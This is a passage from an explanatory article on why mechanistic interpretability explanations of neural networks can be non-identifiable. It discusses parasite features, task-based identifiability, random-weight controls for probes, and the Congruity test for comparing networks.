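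The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. Testing on new material can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but passing such a test does not prove that the network uses the algorithm.

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If the model has a variable for the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

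A simplified version shows how a false carry variable can pass this test. Suppose the activations contain two unrelated coordinates:

- c is 1 if the sum needs a carry and −1 if it does not, and later layers ignore it.
- t is 0 on every ordinary input, and setting it to another value adds 10 × t to the answer.

A linear map can replace c and t with u = c + 2t and v = c. Swapping u while v stays fixed sets t to half the difference between the source's c and the base's c. For example, suppose the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry (c = −1), and the base is 27 + 64, which does (c = 1). The swap sets t to (−1 − 1)/2 = −1, so the answer falls by 10. If both sums need a carry, t stays at 0 and the answer does not change. Under every swap, u behaves as a real carry variable would, yet the network does not use c for anything. The paper's term for such a variable is "parasite feature."

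In the real model, rotations could not align the carry variable, but a map that added an invertible linear transformation of two dimensions could. Deleting those two dimensions reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could have hidden a larger effect. A stronger reason for doubt is that similar maps could use the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than 10. Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the gender of the subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. This map strongly affected the verbs that a Pythia model predicted.

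Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. In ordinary subject-verb agreement the two could line up, but in the two parasitic cases they were perpendicular. They also point out that a parasite feature need not be tied with anything, since a spurious alignment could be the only one that passes.

### Why these are not Markov-equivalent graphs

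Markov-equivalent graphs have the same variables, and when they disagree about the direction of an arrow, setting the right variable shows which direction is correct. The ties in this section remain after interventions such as interchange swaps, and they aren't about the direction of arrows.

The tied explanations differ in their choice of variables. Two circuits may include different neurons, and two alignments may match the same step to different combinations of neurons. Every causal fact about the individual neurons can already be worked out from the weights, so an experiment cannot uncover a missing one. The analyst still has to choose which smaller description to accept, and that depends partly on what they require of it. These ties are also harder to summarise than a Markov equivalence class, which a single CPDAG can represent. Méloux and colleagues had to count their explanations one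 by one.

### Stating the task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making those requirements explicit. The paper scores an explanation by its average error over a set of questions. It defines an interpretability task by the distribution of questions, the admissible explanations, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation achieves the lowest error. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme, with swaps as the questions, alignments as the admissible explanations, and the share of wrong predictions as the error.

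The paper works through the toy network from the first section, in which nodes A and B each copy an input bit X and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The admissible explanations are the four circuits that contain neither node, only A, only B, or both. A circuit sets any node outside it to 0 and ignores interventions on that node. The error rates below assume that X is 1 half the time.

| Nodes in the circuit | Ordinary runs | do(A = 0) | do(A = 1) | do(B = 0) | do(B = 1) |
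|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits containing only A, only B, and both nodes tie on ordinary runs. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both nodes, although it is the only one that gives the correct answer to every question. A and B remain tied under any preference that treats the two nodes alike, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Adding the questions about interventions breaks the three-way tie in favour of the circuit with both nodes.

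Single ablations can mislead in the same network. Setting A to 0 leaves the output equal to X, and so does setting B to 0. A search that drops every node whose removal makes no difference would therefore end with the empty circuit, the worst of the four. The interventions are informative, but the search would use them only to check whether the output changed, not whether each circuit predicted the result.

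When some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but never add new ones, so an analyst cannot make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions. If several remain, the paper's advice is to report them all. For ordinary runs of the toy network, the right report is that either pathway is enough, not that the behaviour is located in A. Publishing a CPDAG instead of one arbitrary DAG follows the same principle.

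### Controls with random weights

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of tests. The equivalent check in interpretability is to apply the same method to networks with random weights. If B random networks are available, the p-value is

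p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. In the experiment with names, the nonlinear map scored 100% on untrained models of every size. No trained model can score higher, so the formula would give p = 1, and even a perfect score would be no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

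*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports results for probes that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random versions only at the middle layers.

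The third test used a probe to predict the coordinates of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. The word vectors that enter the model already explained about 45% of the variance. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end, while the trained model stayed clearly above 38% in its final layers. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in their input. If a layer fails the control, the probe gives no evidence that training put the information there, though the layer may still contain it.

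Such controls need not take much compute. Instead of using a whole random network, a researcher can scramble a single block of layers, rotate one layer's activations at random, or shuffle the labels. But these controls do not show which of two tied explanations is correct, because two incompatible circuits in a trained network could both outperform every random network.

### Ways to break a tie

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed simplicity and other explanatory virtues as criteria for interpretability. These criteria can considerably shorten a list of candidate explanations, but they are less convincing as a way to choose just one. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one. Choosing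 by simplicity works even less well in the toy network, where the simplest circuits predict the wrong results for some interventions.

Restricting the alignment map is another kind of simplicity rule. It prevents the map from doing arbitrary calculations, but it also assumes that the network stores the relevant information in that restricted form. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Parasite features are possible even with rotations, though under stricter conditions than with general linear maps.

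More varied interventions are the most direct remedy for overdetermination. If the analyst can list the candidate explanations, they can use Interventional Separation Selection to search for interventions for which the candidates predict different results. But in a large network, the redundant pathway may depend on the prompt, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

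In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without trying to say what it is. A circuit can have many interpretations, and an interpretation can be implemented by many circuits, so they compare whole families of implementations. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

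Their test, called Congruity, makes variants of each network that should keep its algorithm, for instance by altering parts outside its circuit. In each round it asks, for both networks, whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear function converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, the answer should be yes about half the time, as with a coin flip. The score is

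1 − |average number of yes answers per round − 1|

One yes per round, out of two questions, gives a score of 1. Two yes answers in every round give 0.

Sun and Toneva checked this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of naming the recipient, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

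This could save a lot of work, because an explanation of a small model would carry over to a larger one with the same interpretation. But the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia depend on an earlier choice of which parts belong to the circuit, and that choice may have been tied with others. A description vague enough to fit almost any network also makes almost any two networks equivalent, and Sun and Toneva show that their guarantees weaken as an interpretation becomes more general.

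### When a tie does no harm

Some researchers see no need for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation with classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. A similar argument arose in a dispute over interventions that work by activating pathways the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues objected that the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the explanations still predict and control the network's behaviour.

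The argument is sound for questions on which all the tied explanations agree. Anyone who only wants to predict the toy network's output from X can use the circuit with A, the one with B or the one with both. Someone who wants to disable the network cannot use them interchangeably, because the circuit with A implies that removing A is enough, when B would keep the output unchanged. With a list of tied explanations, an analyst can work out the answer under each, as Maathuis and colleagues do across a Markov equivalence class, and check whether the answers differ.

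People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm need stronger evidence, because it has to single that algorithm out. The risk of the pragmatic view is that an explanation good for one purpose gets used for another. For example, the false carry-variable explanation of Llama correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps the variable between two sums. It also suggests that deleting the variable's two dimensions should ruin any addition that needs a carry, but the model still added almost as well after the deletion.
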